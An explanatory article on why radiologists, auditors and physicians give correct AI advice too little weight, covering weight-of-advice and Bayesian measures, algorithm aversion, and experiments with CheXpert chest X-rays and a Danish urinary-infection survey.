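# Why expert professionals underweight and overrule correct AI advice

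## What it means to give correct AI advice too little weight

Physicians, radiologists, auditors and other professionals now often make decisions with an AI system's output in front of them. AI advice here means any such output, including a probability of disease, a box drawn on a scan, an estimate of a loss or a written diagnosis. The professional makes the final decision, and in principle the two together should do better than either alone, but often they do not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In a yes-or-no task, people do worse than the AI only if they reject its advice when it is right more often than they catch it when it is wrong.

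A breast-screening study from Strasbourg contains a plain example. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had two readers examine mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either a radiologist or a commercial AI program, Breast-SlimView, and drew boxes around suspicious areas. A second radiologist could then keep a box, dismiss it or add a new one, and the second radiologist's decision stood. In one case the program boxed a real cancer in the right breast and also boxed a harmless area in the left. The second radiologist dismissed the cancer. (The scans were old ones with known outcomes, so no patient's care depended on the reading.)

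Second readers in the study dismissed a correctly marked cancer 13 times, and each time the program rather than a human first reader had made the mark. Distrust of AI may not explain all of these dismissals, because in six of the 13 readings the radiologist did not know whether the box came from the program or from a colleague. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. The same radiologists also correctly removed 81 of the 177 boxes that the program had drawn around benign microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits), but only 9 of the 42 it had drawn around benign masses.

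Overruling AI advice means deciding against it, whether rightly or wrongly. Underweighting it means moving one's judgment towards the advice by less than its accuracy warrants. A physician can underweight advice without overruling it, for instance by raising a probability from 60% to 65% when the evidence supported 85%, and then giving the same treatment anyway. The Strasbourg case involved overruling correct advice, but it does not by itself prove underweighting, because a reader who gave every box the right weight would still occasionally dismiss a real cancer. To establish underweighting, a researcher needs many cases and a standard for how much weight would have been right.

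### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

A simple recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrules it, which gives four possible outcomes. Mishra and colleagues counted these outcomes in an experiment with 240 members of the public, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions.

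| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | 54.2% | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Person overrules it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrulings were mistakes. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they overruled 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But they were correct only 63.9% of the time, and would have been correct 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice. A study of this problem has to count both how often people overrule correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. These participants were lay people pricing cars, so their results don't show how often a radiologist makes either mistake.

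Overall accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of judgment. In the same experiment, one group saw only the AI's verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%), mostly because it agreed with the AI more often and the AI was right three times in four. It followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). If the AI had been right only half the time and each group had kept the same rates of following and overruling it, both would have scored about 56%.

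The share of advice that people follow is no better as a summary. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. With that same follow rate, people are correct in every case if they overrule the AI only when it is wrong, and in 33.3% of cases if they overrule it only when it is right.

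A study needs to report both how often people rejected right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar figures for 122 hard items, most of which the AI got wrong. With one form of assistance, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure makes it hard to believe that these people trusted the AI too little, though someone who saw only the first might conclude that.

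The measured rate of under-reliance depends on which cases a researcher includes in the denominator. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Some researchers therefore record a first answer before showing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Among those where the AI was right, it defines under-reliance as the share in which the person does not switch to the AI's answer. If the AI is right in 100 cases, and a physician initially agrees in 70 of them and switches in 12 of the other 30, she has rejected correct advice in 18% of all cases but in 60% of the disagreements. Both figures accurately describe the same behaviour, so a reader who compares one study's 18% with another's 60% would mistake a difference in denominators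 for a difference in behaviour.

### Weight of advice

Many judgments are numbers, and there a person can go part of the way. Psychologists have long studied this with what they call the judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes: a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. When the judge gives an estimate both before and after the advice, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

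weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor expects a client to lose $10 million on unpaid loans, an AI model estimates $20 million, and the auditor settles on $12 million. The weight she gave the advice is (12 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

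Whether 0.2 is too low depends on how accurate the two sources are. Suppose that both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing the auditor's error tells one nothing about the AI's. Write w for the weight on the AI. The variance of the final estimate's error (the average squared error) is then

(1 − w)² × (auditor's error variance) + w² × (AI's error variance)

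and the w that makes this smallest is

best weight on the AI = auditor's error variance ÷ (auditor's error variance + AI's error variance)

The larger the auditor's typical error, the more weight the AI's estimate should get. If the auditor's typical error is $10 million and the AI's is $8 million, the variances are 100 and 64, and the best weight for the AI's estimate is 100 ÷ 164, or about 0.61. The auditor's final estimate should have been near $16.1 million.

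Giving the AI's estimate slightly less than the best weight adds little error, but giving it far less adds a lot. At the best weight, the combined estimate has a typical error of about $6.2 million, compared with $10 million for the auditor alone and $8 million for the AI alone. A plain average does almost as well, at $6.4 million. At a weight of 0.2, the typical error rises to about $8.2 million. In this example, any weight below about 0.22 leaves the auditor less accurate than if she had copied the AI's number.

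The weight of 0.61 depends on the assumptions. If the auditor and the AI tend to err in the same direction because both rely on the same accounts, the best weight shifts towards whichever is more accurate, and combining the two helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the AI should get about 0.71. If the AI's estimates are consistently too high or too low, the auditor has to correct for that before using the formula. The typical errors are also averages over many cases, so an auditor who knows something important about this particular client that isn't in the AI's data may well be right to give the AI less than 0.61 this time.

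### Odds, likelihood ratios and log-odds

A diagnosis is usually a judgment about the probability that a condition is present, rather than an estimate of a quantity such as a dollar amount. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising that probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance of a tumour is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25; a 50% chance is odds of 1. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Imagine an AI program that flags 80% of scans with a tumour and 20% of scans without one. A flag from this program has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or one quarter, and so counts against a tumour. Bayes' theorem then needs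 one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A radiologist who put the chance of a tumour at 20% should raise it to 50% after seeing the flag, a change in odds from 0.25 to 1.

The probability of cancer after a flag depends as much on how common cancer is among the people screened as on the flag itself. Sossavi and colleagues take 0.6% as the frequency of cancer in ordinary screening, which gives odds of about 0.006. The same flag raises those odds to about 0.024, a probability of 2.4%. About 98 flags in 100 would be false alarms, and a radiologist who found most of them unconvincing would be weighing the evidence correctly. What to do at 2.4% is a separate question, which depends on the harm done by a missed cancer and by a needless recall. A 2.4% probability is not negligible by screening standards. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to the 0.6% frequency,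 only 2.7% of the recalls that followed an AI first reading turned out to be cancer.

Multiplication becomes addition if one takes logarithms, and researchers often work with log-odds for this reason. Odds of 1 have a log-odds of 0; a probability of 20% is about −1.39 and a probability of 80% is about +1.39. For a radiologist with her own reading of the scan and an AI's reading, the rule is

final log-odds = starting log-odds + log likelihood ratio of her reading + log likelihood ratio of the AI's reading

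This holds if the two readings are independent once one knows whether the tumour is there. If both are based on the same shadow on the film, adding them counts the shadow twice.

On this scale, a person who underweights the AI's advice behaves as if the AI's term were multiplied by too small a number. With a multiplier of one half, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 2 (its square root), and the radiologist who started at 20% moves to 33% when she should have reached 50%. One experiment gave radiologists AI probabilities and measured their use of the advice in this way.

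Many AI systems give a probability rather than a flag, and that probability usually already takes into account the overall frequency of the condition. If 20% of patients have tumours and the AI gives 50% for this one, the new information in its output is a likelihood ratio of 4 (odds of 1 divided by odds of 0.25). Someone who starts from the 20% should multiply those odds by 4 and not by anything larger. The AI's probability can be taken at face value only if the system is calibrated. Calibration, in an AI or a person, is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. Among all the patients to whom a calibrated system gives 70%, about 70% have the condition. If only half do, the system is overconfident, and a physician who discounts its figures is correcting an error.

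### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

These measures don't show why the weight is low. One possible reason is algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice because a machine produced it. The term has had several meanings. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) traces its popularity to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who used it for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human forecasters. A 2019 definition is more useful for professional advice. It defines algorithm aversion as discounting advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a human. People sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore named algorithm appreciation.

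A low weight of advice is not evidence of aversion under the 2019 definition. The auditor who gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.2 might have given a colleague's advice the same weight, which would suggest that she discounts advice in general. Testing for aversion requires giving people the same advice, labeled as human for some and as AI for others.

Antoniou separates two reasons people might give an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's. They may believe that algorithms are less able than humans, or they may dislike using algorithms whatever their ability. Better information about the AI's accuracy should shrink a gap that comes from beliefs, but should have little effect on one that comes from dislike. In her online experiment, participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and learned that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots.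 They did not favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to explain.

That null result is less surprising given the wider evidence. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economics experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people sometimes resist algorithms and sometimes favor them. In a study of teacher hiring in Ghana, evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and relied on their own grading habits, and full automation did better than people with AI assistance. In a set of prediction experiments, however, participants were more likely to follow poor advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, and they lost money as a result. Investors choosing between a human and an algorithm to manage their money cared mostly about returns. When real donations were at stake, people delegated moral choices more readily to an AI than to another person. Reliance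 can also change within a single task, as when forecasters under time pressure became less sure of their own forecasts and relied more on the algorithm.

Another experiment in the survey bears directly on the auditor's 0.2. Participants made too little use of both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. The AI condition alone would have looked like algorithm aversion, but the researcher thinks people do not like giving up the decision.

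Irlenbusch concludes that neither aversion nor appreciation describes people in general, and that reliance on AI varies with the task, the incentives and the information people have. He calls the ideal "calibrated reliance", which means using AI when it improves decisions and holding back when it does not. This differs from calibrated confidence. The survey is selective and does not estimate an average effect, and Irlenbusch warns that laboratory and online results may not carry over to other settings. But a general aversion to algorithms would have to show up far more consistently than it does in the survey's findings. When a radiologist or an auditor gives correct AI advice too little weight, aversion is one hypothesis among several and has to be tested separately.

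## How radiologists combine AI probabilities with their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight professional radiologists gave an AI's probabilities when reading chest X-rays, and how much they should have given. The radiologists adjusted their estimates towards the AI's, but by less than they should have, and on average they became no more accurate. Underweighting explains only part of that result, because they also treated the AI's probabilities as new evidence when much of that information repeated what they had already seen in the X-ray. This second mistake can explain why the AI's help made some readings worse.

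### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists and gave them the records of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, a radiologist used a slider to give the probability that a finding was present, and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings. An airspace opacity is a pale area on the film where the lung should look dark because it is full of air. A cardiomediastinal abnormality is something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest.

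The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding. CheXpert is old by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little about newer systems from its accuracy relative to radiologists. How radiologists revise their opinions after seeing a probability is less likely to have changed.

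The researchers had radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert had.

Three groups of radiologists went through these conditions in different ways, because every arrangement has some weakness:

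- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Their readings give a clean estimate of the AI's average effect, but cannot show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changed.
- 33 radiologists from VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group, read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The gap seems to have worked. Their answers moved towards the AI's figure when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.
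- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Forgetting does not matter in this arrangement, but a second look at a film could change an answer by itself.

The participants had some idea of what the AI could do. Before starting, they saw figures on its accuracy and fifty example X-rays with its output, and they had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had worked with AI tools for radiology before. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They also seem to have taken the work seriously, since they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

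Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer, but most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, patients tend to get it only if a radiologist already suspected something. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They averaged the five specialists' probabilities, counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%, and measured accuracy as agreement with that result.

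### Accuracy with and without help

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the finding than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on how a reader ranks patients, so a reader whose probabilities are all ten points too high is not penalized.

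CheXpert's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have agreed with the specialists more closely by copying it. It beat 89% of radiologists at spotting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but only 42% at spotting edema (fluid in the lung). The researchers fitted a formula that combined the AI's probability with an unassisted radiologist's, and this combination reached 0.88. The improvement means that the radiologists' readings contained information that CheXpert's did not, and that someone who weighed both properly could have beaten either.

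When radiologists saw the AI's probability, the average gap between their estimate and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, or about four percentage points. But their estimates came no closer to the specialists' judgments. If a finding counts as 100% when present and 0% when absent, radiologists with only the X-ray were off by 22.6 points on average. Seeing the AI's probability increased that error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. It also made them about 4% slower.

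Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, scored the same 227 radiologists on yes-or-no answers across 15 findings. The AI outperformed most of them, but their accuracy rose only slightly, from 90.09% without it to 90.61% with it. Both scores are high because most patients have few of the 15 findings.

Clinical history reduced the average miss by 0.9 points, or 4.0%. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on the film, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but without a cough the chance of cancer goes up. A radiologist who knows about the cough can therefore add useful information even to a more accurate AI that has only the image. Some histories were very brief, though, and one was the single word "Trauma".

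The benefit of history is also less certain than the main estimate suggests. The specialists who set the standard had read the histories too, which may have favoured radiologists who had them. The researchers found no gain from history when they built a standard from other participants' readings of the X-ray alone. When they kept the original standard but excluded the patients on whom the specialists were undecided, the gain fell to 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

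### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The AI's average effect was close to zero because gains on some patients cancelled losses on others. When CheXpert gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw that figure came closer to the specialists than those who did not. Seeing a probability of roughly 20% to 60% made radiologists less accurate, both in their stated probabilities and in their follow-up decisions. There was some sign of improvement between 60% and 80%, but few patients had AI probabilities that high.

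Radiologists lost accuracy in the middle range because they used the AI's probabilities badly, not because they distrusted them. A radiologist who ignored CheXpert completely would have been exactly as accurate with it as without it. One who reasoned correctly, with correct beliefs about the AI's reliability, could only gain on average from seeing its output, since she could always disregard it.

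Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reached a compatible result by reanalysing the work of 140 of these radiologists across 15 findings and sorting their readings by the AI's error. The further CheXpert's prediction was from the right answer, the less it helped. Inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' readings worse overall, so they were not ignoring the AI.

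Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the probability the radiologist had given without AI. AI help improved readings where the radiologist had been unsure and worsened them where she had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of this pattern could arise without any AI, because a radiologist who reads the same film twice rarely gives the same probability both times. If she said 2% the first time, her second answer can't be much lower but may well be higher. Most such patients don't have the finding, so a higher answer will usually look like a mistake.

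Yu and colleagues warn about this effect, known as reversion to the mean. In their data, radiologists with large errors seemed to gain more from the AI, but the link disappeared once they measured errors and gains on separate patients. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because the probability is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it, so the harm from middling probabilities is the better evidence.

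### The updating equation

To work out what the radiologists were doing with the AI's figure, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to describe departures from Bayes' theorem. In log-odds, it is

log-odds she reports with the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's figure) + d × (log-odds of her own reading)

The log-odds of the radiologist's own reading come from the probability she gave without the AI. That probability already reflects how common the finding is and what she saw on the film, so the equation needs no separate prior. The weight she puts on her own reading is d, and the weight she puts on the AI's evidence is b. Both weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' theorem. The researchers call it automation neglect when she gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own reading (b < d), and automation bias when she gives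 it more (b > d).

The likelihood ratio for an AI probability of 80% is how many times more often the AI gives 80% to patients with the finding than to patients without it. This ratio depends on which patients are compared. A radiologist should compare only patients she would rate the same way as the current one, because the ratio then measures what the AI adds to what she already knows. Comparing all patients is easier, but it treats everything in the AI's figure as new information, including what she has already taken into account. A radiologist who does this treats the AI's reading and her own as independent, an error the researchers call signal dependence neglect.

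The two readings were far from independent. Among patients who the specialists judged did not have a finding, unassisted radiologists still gave higher probabilities to those CheXpert rated higher. Both readings were based on the same image and tended to contain the same mistakes.

To estimate what the AI added, the researchers took readings that radiologists had made without it and trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities together. The difference between that prediction and the radiologist's own probability, in log-odds, is the evidence the AI adds. They then fitted the equation to 11,420 readings by the 68 radiologists who had seen the same patients with and without the AI. A single reading is a noisy measure of what a radiologist thinks, so they used other radiologists' readings of the same film to correct for this.

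They did this under three assumptions about how radiologists treat the AI's figure:

| What radiologists do | b (weight on the AI) | d (weight on own reading) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Allow for the overlap, one finding at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Allow for the overlap, using all findings together | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The misfit column (the J-statistic) measures how strongly the equation's errors still vary with information that should be unrelated to them, so a lower value means a better fit. The assumption that radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than the two alternatives, which formal tests reject. It also explains why radiologists on average raised their own probability when CheXpert gave one between 20% and 60%, although someone following Bayes' theorem would have lowered it. No other model that the researchers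 compared on this point predicts the rise.

A b of 0.26 is a heavy discount. If 20% of patients have a finding and a calibrated AI gives a patient an 80% probability of having it, the AI's figure alone has a likelihood ratio of 16, which a weight of 0.26 reduces to about 2. Part of the 16 is evidence that the radiologist had already used, so the real discount is smaller than the drop from 16 to 2.

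### Why underweighting alone does no harm

A radiologist might allow correctly for the overlap and give her own reading full weight, but multiply the AI's evidence by 0.26. She would then move about a quarter of the way from her own log-odds to the correct log-odds, so her estimate would always fall between the two.

Suppose she orders follow-up whenever the probability passes some threshold. If she underweights the AI and still crosses the threshold, the right answer must lie beyond it too. The AI therefore cannot turn a right decision into a wrong one, though it may fail to correct a wrong one. If she overweights the AI, with a b of 2 for example, she could overshoot and cross a threshold that the right answer doesn't reach.

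The guarantee requires d to be exactly 1. A d of 0.88 pulls a radiologist's own estimate slightly towards 50%, whatever the AI's figure is. The follow-up decisions in the experiment imply that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile once the probability passes one third. If she puts the probability of a finding at 32% and the AI adds no information, a d of 0.88 moves her estimate to 34%, and she orders a follow-up she would otherwise have skipped. Such errors are small, and Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to be a useful guide.

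Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous because it can move her estimate in the wrong direction. This can happen with any b above zero, since b changes only how far the estimate moves.

### Two illustrative cases

The two cases below apply the estimated weights to invented patients. In both, 20% of patients have the finding (about 15% did in the experiment) and the AI is calibrated. The figures are rounded log-odds, with probabilities in brackets.

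| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own reading | −0.85 (30%) | −2.20 (10%) |
| AI's figure | +1.39 (80%) | −0.41 (40%) |
| AI's evidence, ignoring the overlap (its log-odds minus the base rate's, which are −1.39) | +2.77 | +0.98 |
| Her answer under the model | 0.26 × 2.77 − 0.88 × 0.85, just below 0 (49%) | 0.26 × 0.98 − 0.88 × 2.20 = −1.68 (16%) |
| What the AI's figure truly adds | +1.5 | −0.3 |
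| Right answer | −0.85 + 1.5 = +0.65 (66%) | −2.20 − 0.3 = −2.50 (8%) |

In case A, the radiologist moves from 30% to 49% when she should have gone to 66%. She has underweighted the AI, but seeing it still helped, because it moved her closer to the right answer and correctly took her past the one-third threshold. Her heavy discount also partly made up for double counting the overlap between the two sources. If she had ignored the overlap and given both sources full weight, she would have ended up at 87%, which is about as far above 66% as 49% is below it.

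In case B, the radiologist should lower her estimate, but she raises it. The AI's probability of 40% is twice the base rate, so she treats it as evidence for the finding, which it would be if taken by itself. For this patient, it is weak evidence against the finding. The film might show an old scar, for example, which she recognises as harmless but which tends to raise the AI's probability. Among patients with such scars, the AI might typically give 40% when the film shows nothing else and 60% when there is also disease. A figure of 40% is then mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate from 10% to 8%.

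She goes up to 16% instead. The weight of 0.88 on her own reading would take her to about 13% by itself, which accounts for a little under half of the rise. The rest comes from misreading the AI's figure. Her decision doesn't change, since 16% is still well below the one-third threshold, but a radiologist who started nearer the threshold could have crossed it.

Cases like B were common in the experiment. The researchers estimated that ignoring the overlap would reverse the correct direction of movement in 22.5% of readings, where the AI's help increased the average miss by 4.2 points. In another 52.4%, ignoring the overlap would exaggerate the AI's evidence without reversing the direction, and the average miss grew by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, it would do neither, and the average miss shrank by 9.5 points. The weighted average of these changes is almost zero. For someone who followed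 Bayes' theorem, the same calculation gives an improvement of nearly 8 points, about a third of the radiologists' average miss.

The model correctly predicts the direction of all these changes but not their size. For example, it predicts a reduction of only 1.8 points for the readings in which the miss shrank by 9.5 points. Regression to the mean may have inflated the observed changes, because the grouping depends partly on what each radiologist said without the AI.

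### How firm the estimates are

The researchers used the consensus of five experts as the correct answers in this experiment, but those experts may have been wrong together. Such errors would affect the claim that radiologists underweight the AI, because the right weight depends on how accurate the AI is. When the researchers judged everyone against the participants' own pooled readings instead, CheXpert fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th, so a radiologist had less reason to defer to it by that standard. The finding that the AI did not improve average accuracy holds up better. The researchers rescored the data in six other ways, and the AI's average effect stayed within one point of zero in five of them. In the sixth, the AI made readings worse by 1.9 points.

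The researchers preregistered the experiment but not the procedure for estimating and comparing the updating models, which left more room for choices made after seeing the data. However, two results support the model. When fitted to all the findings for which CheXpert gave a prediction, it again outperforms the alternatives, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 1.07. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first issued the study as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, without peer review, and in their November 2025 revision they found the same two errors using a different statistical technique.

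The evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap is stronger than the evidence that they strongly favoured their own reading over the AI's. The estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d use the radiologists' stated probabilities as given. As a check, the researchers recalibrated these probabilities, so that a radiologist's unassisted "10%" became the frequency with which such patients actually had the finding. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, but the weights changed to 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on the radiologist's own reading. These weights imply that radiologists treat the two sources almost alike and make too little use of both.

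The method also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. If she noticed something on the film that those probabilities don't reflect, the estimate of what the AI added will be wrong.

The effect of AI also varies a good deal between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of radiologists improved with the AI. Among Yu and colleagues' 140 radiologists, the effect across all 15 findings ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, though some of that spread is chance. Years of experience did not predict who gained, while Martin found larger gains among radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy.

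These results don't explain why b was low. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how CheXpert behaves. Paying some of them for accuracy made no detectable difference. They readily revised their estimates downwards, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply afraid to rule anything out. The experiment also didn't test for algorithm aversion, because no radiologist received the same probabilities from a human colleague.

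The radiologists also had little time to get used to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI program for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the program's positive results, but by the second year only 12%. The weight that professionals give an AI can evidently change a lot with use. It is harder to tell whether the change was an improvement, because the radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right or may just have checked it less, and patient mortality stayed the same throughout.

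### Which cases to give to whom

If radiologists use an AI's probability badly, a hospital might do better to withhold it from them in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best arrangement for a hospital that runs the AI first. Depending on the probability, the hospital accepts the AI's answer, sends the film to a radiologist without the probability, or sends it with the probability. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and the AI's at nothing. They assumed that a false alarm costs half as much as a missed finding, and repeated the calculation for many dollar costs of a miss.

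The calculation covers one finding at a time, whereas a real report covers many, and it assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI had already decided some of the cases. Under those assumptions, radiologists who followed Bayes' theorem would work with the AI in most cases once misses were expensive. At $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of airspace-opacity cases alone, because a radiologist would add nothing to them, and the rest would go to a radiologist who could see the AI's probability.

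With the radiologists in the experiment, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide almost every case alone when a missed opacity cost less than $100, because a radiologist's time cost more than the errors she would prevent. As the cost of a miss rose, radiologists took over the films on which the AI was uncertain, up to 51% of the total. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors also saved about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with sending every film to an unassisted radiologist.

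Most films assigned to a radiologist went to one who did not see the AI's probability. When that probability was close to zero, seeing it made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its probability. A radiologist assisted by the AI was therefore the best choice in few cases.

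## Whether the same evidence counts for less when an AI supplies it

The CheXpert experiment did not show whether radiologists discount AI in particular or any second opinion. A researcher can test this by giving all participants the same evidence with the same stated accuracy, and randomly assigning which source each participant is told it came from. Any difference in how the groups use the evidence must then come from their beliefs about its source.

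In studies, auditors and Danish physicians on average gave the same evidence less weight when it came from an AI. But a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI while the rest used it, and the auditors discounted its evidence mainly when their client's own case looked strong.

### Two tests of equal accuracy

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 primary care physicians at the end of 2025 for *AI adoption by human experts*. The physicians came from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics, and these clinics were broadly similar to the rest in size, location and prescribing. The researchers preregistered the study, but the paper has not been peer reviewed.

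The survey was about urinary tract infections. Antibiotics do nothing for many of the other conditions that cause the same symptoms. A laboratory culture can confirm a bacterial infection, but it takes two to four days, and the physician has to decide during the visit whether to prescribe antibiotics. Most physicians therefore use a dipstick, a chemical strip that reacts to signs of white blood cells (leukocytes) in the urine and gives an immediate but often wrong answer.

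Each physician read descriptions of six invented patients that gave each patient's age, sex, symptoms, other illnesses and current prescriptions. For each patient, she estimated the probability of an infection and said whether she would prescribe antibiotics. She then saw a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again. Some physicians always got a dipstick result, while the others always got the output of an AI tool that predicted the culture result from the patient's medical records and a dipstick. The tool was hypothetical, but the researchers asked the physicians to assume that it had clinical approval.

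The researchers told both groups that their test was positive for 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 60% of uninfected patients (its specificity). The AI gave only a yes or a no, partly because radiologists had done badly with CheXpert's intermediate probabilities.

Physicians who saw a dipstick result changed their estimates by 18.48 percentage points on average. Those who saw the AI's result changed theirs by 7.63 points (41%) less.

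By a rough calculation, physicians who ignored the AI account for more than half of this gap. Huang and colleagues counted a physician as ignoring a test if she changed her estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. They found that 34.1% ignored the AI and 6.7% ignored the dipstick. The calculation assumes that these physicians did not change their estimates at all, in which case the others must have changed theirs by an average of about 16 points with the AI and about 20 with the dipstick.

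The physicians had little reason to think that the AI was less accurate than the dipstick. Before the experiment, they estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50%, on average, so the AI's stated accuracy was better than what they expected from a test they already used. The gap between their responses to the two tests was about as large among physicians who had rated the dipstick below its stated accuracy. The physicians also seem to have paid attention to the stated accuracy, because they responded more strongly to positive results in a later part of the survey when it was higher.

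The experiment compared the AI with a dipstick rather than a person, so it does not test algorithm aversion in the 2019 sense. Physicians had also used dipsticks for years, while the AI was new to them. They might have been just as wary of a new laboratory test with the same accuracy, but the experiment did not include one.

The two results also differed slightly as evidence. A dipstick result comes from a fresh urine sample, while the AI used the patient's records, and the physician had already seen some of the same facts in the description. If she had allowed for the patient's diabetes in her first estimate, she would be right to count the AI's result for a little less than the dipstick result. Huang and colleagues treat the same response as right for both. But this overlap would hardly justify ignoring the AI, and the physicians made no allowance for a much more obvious overlap later in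 the survey.

### What each result was worth

If a test comes back positive for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2. The test comes back negative for 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so a negative result has a ratio of one third. A physician who starts with a 50% estimate that the patient is infected should raise it to 67% after a positive result (odds of 2) and lower it to 25% after a negative one (odds of one third). The negative result is more informative, since it should move her estimate by 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for the positive one.

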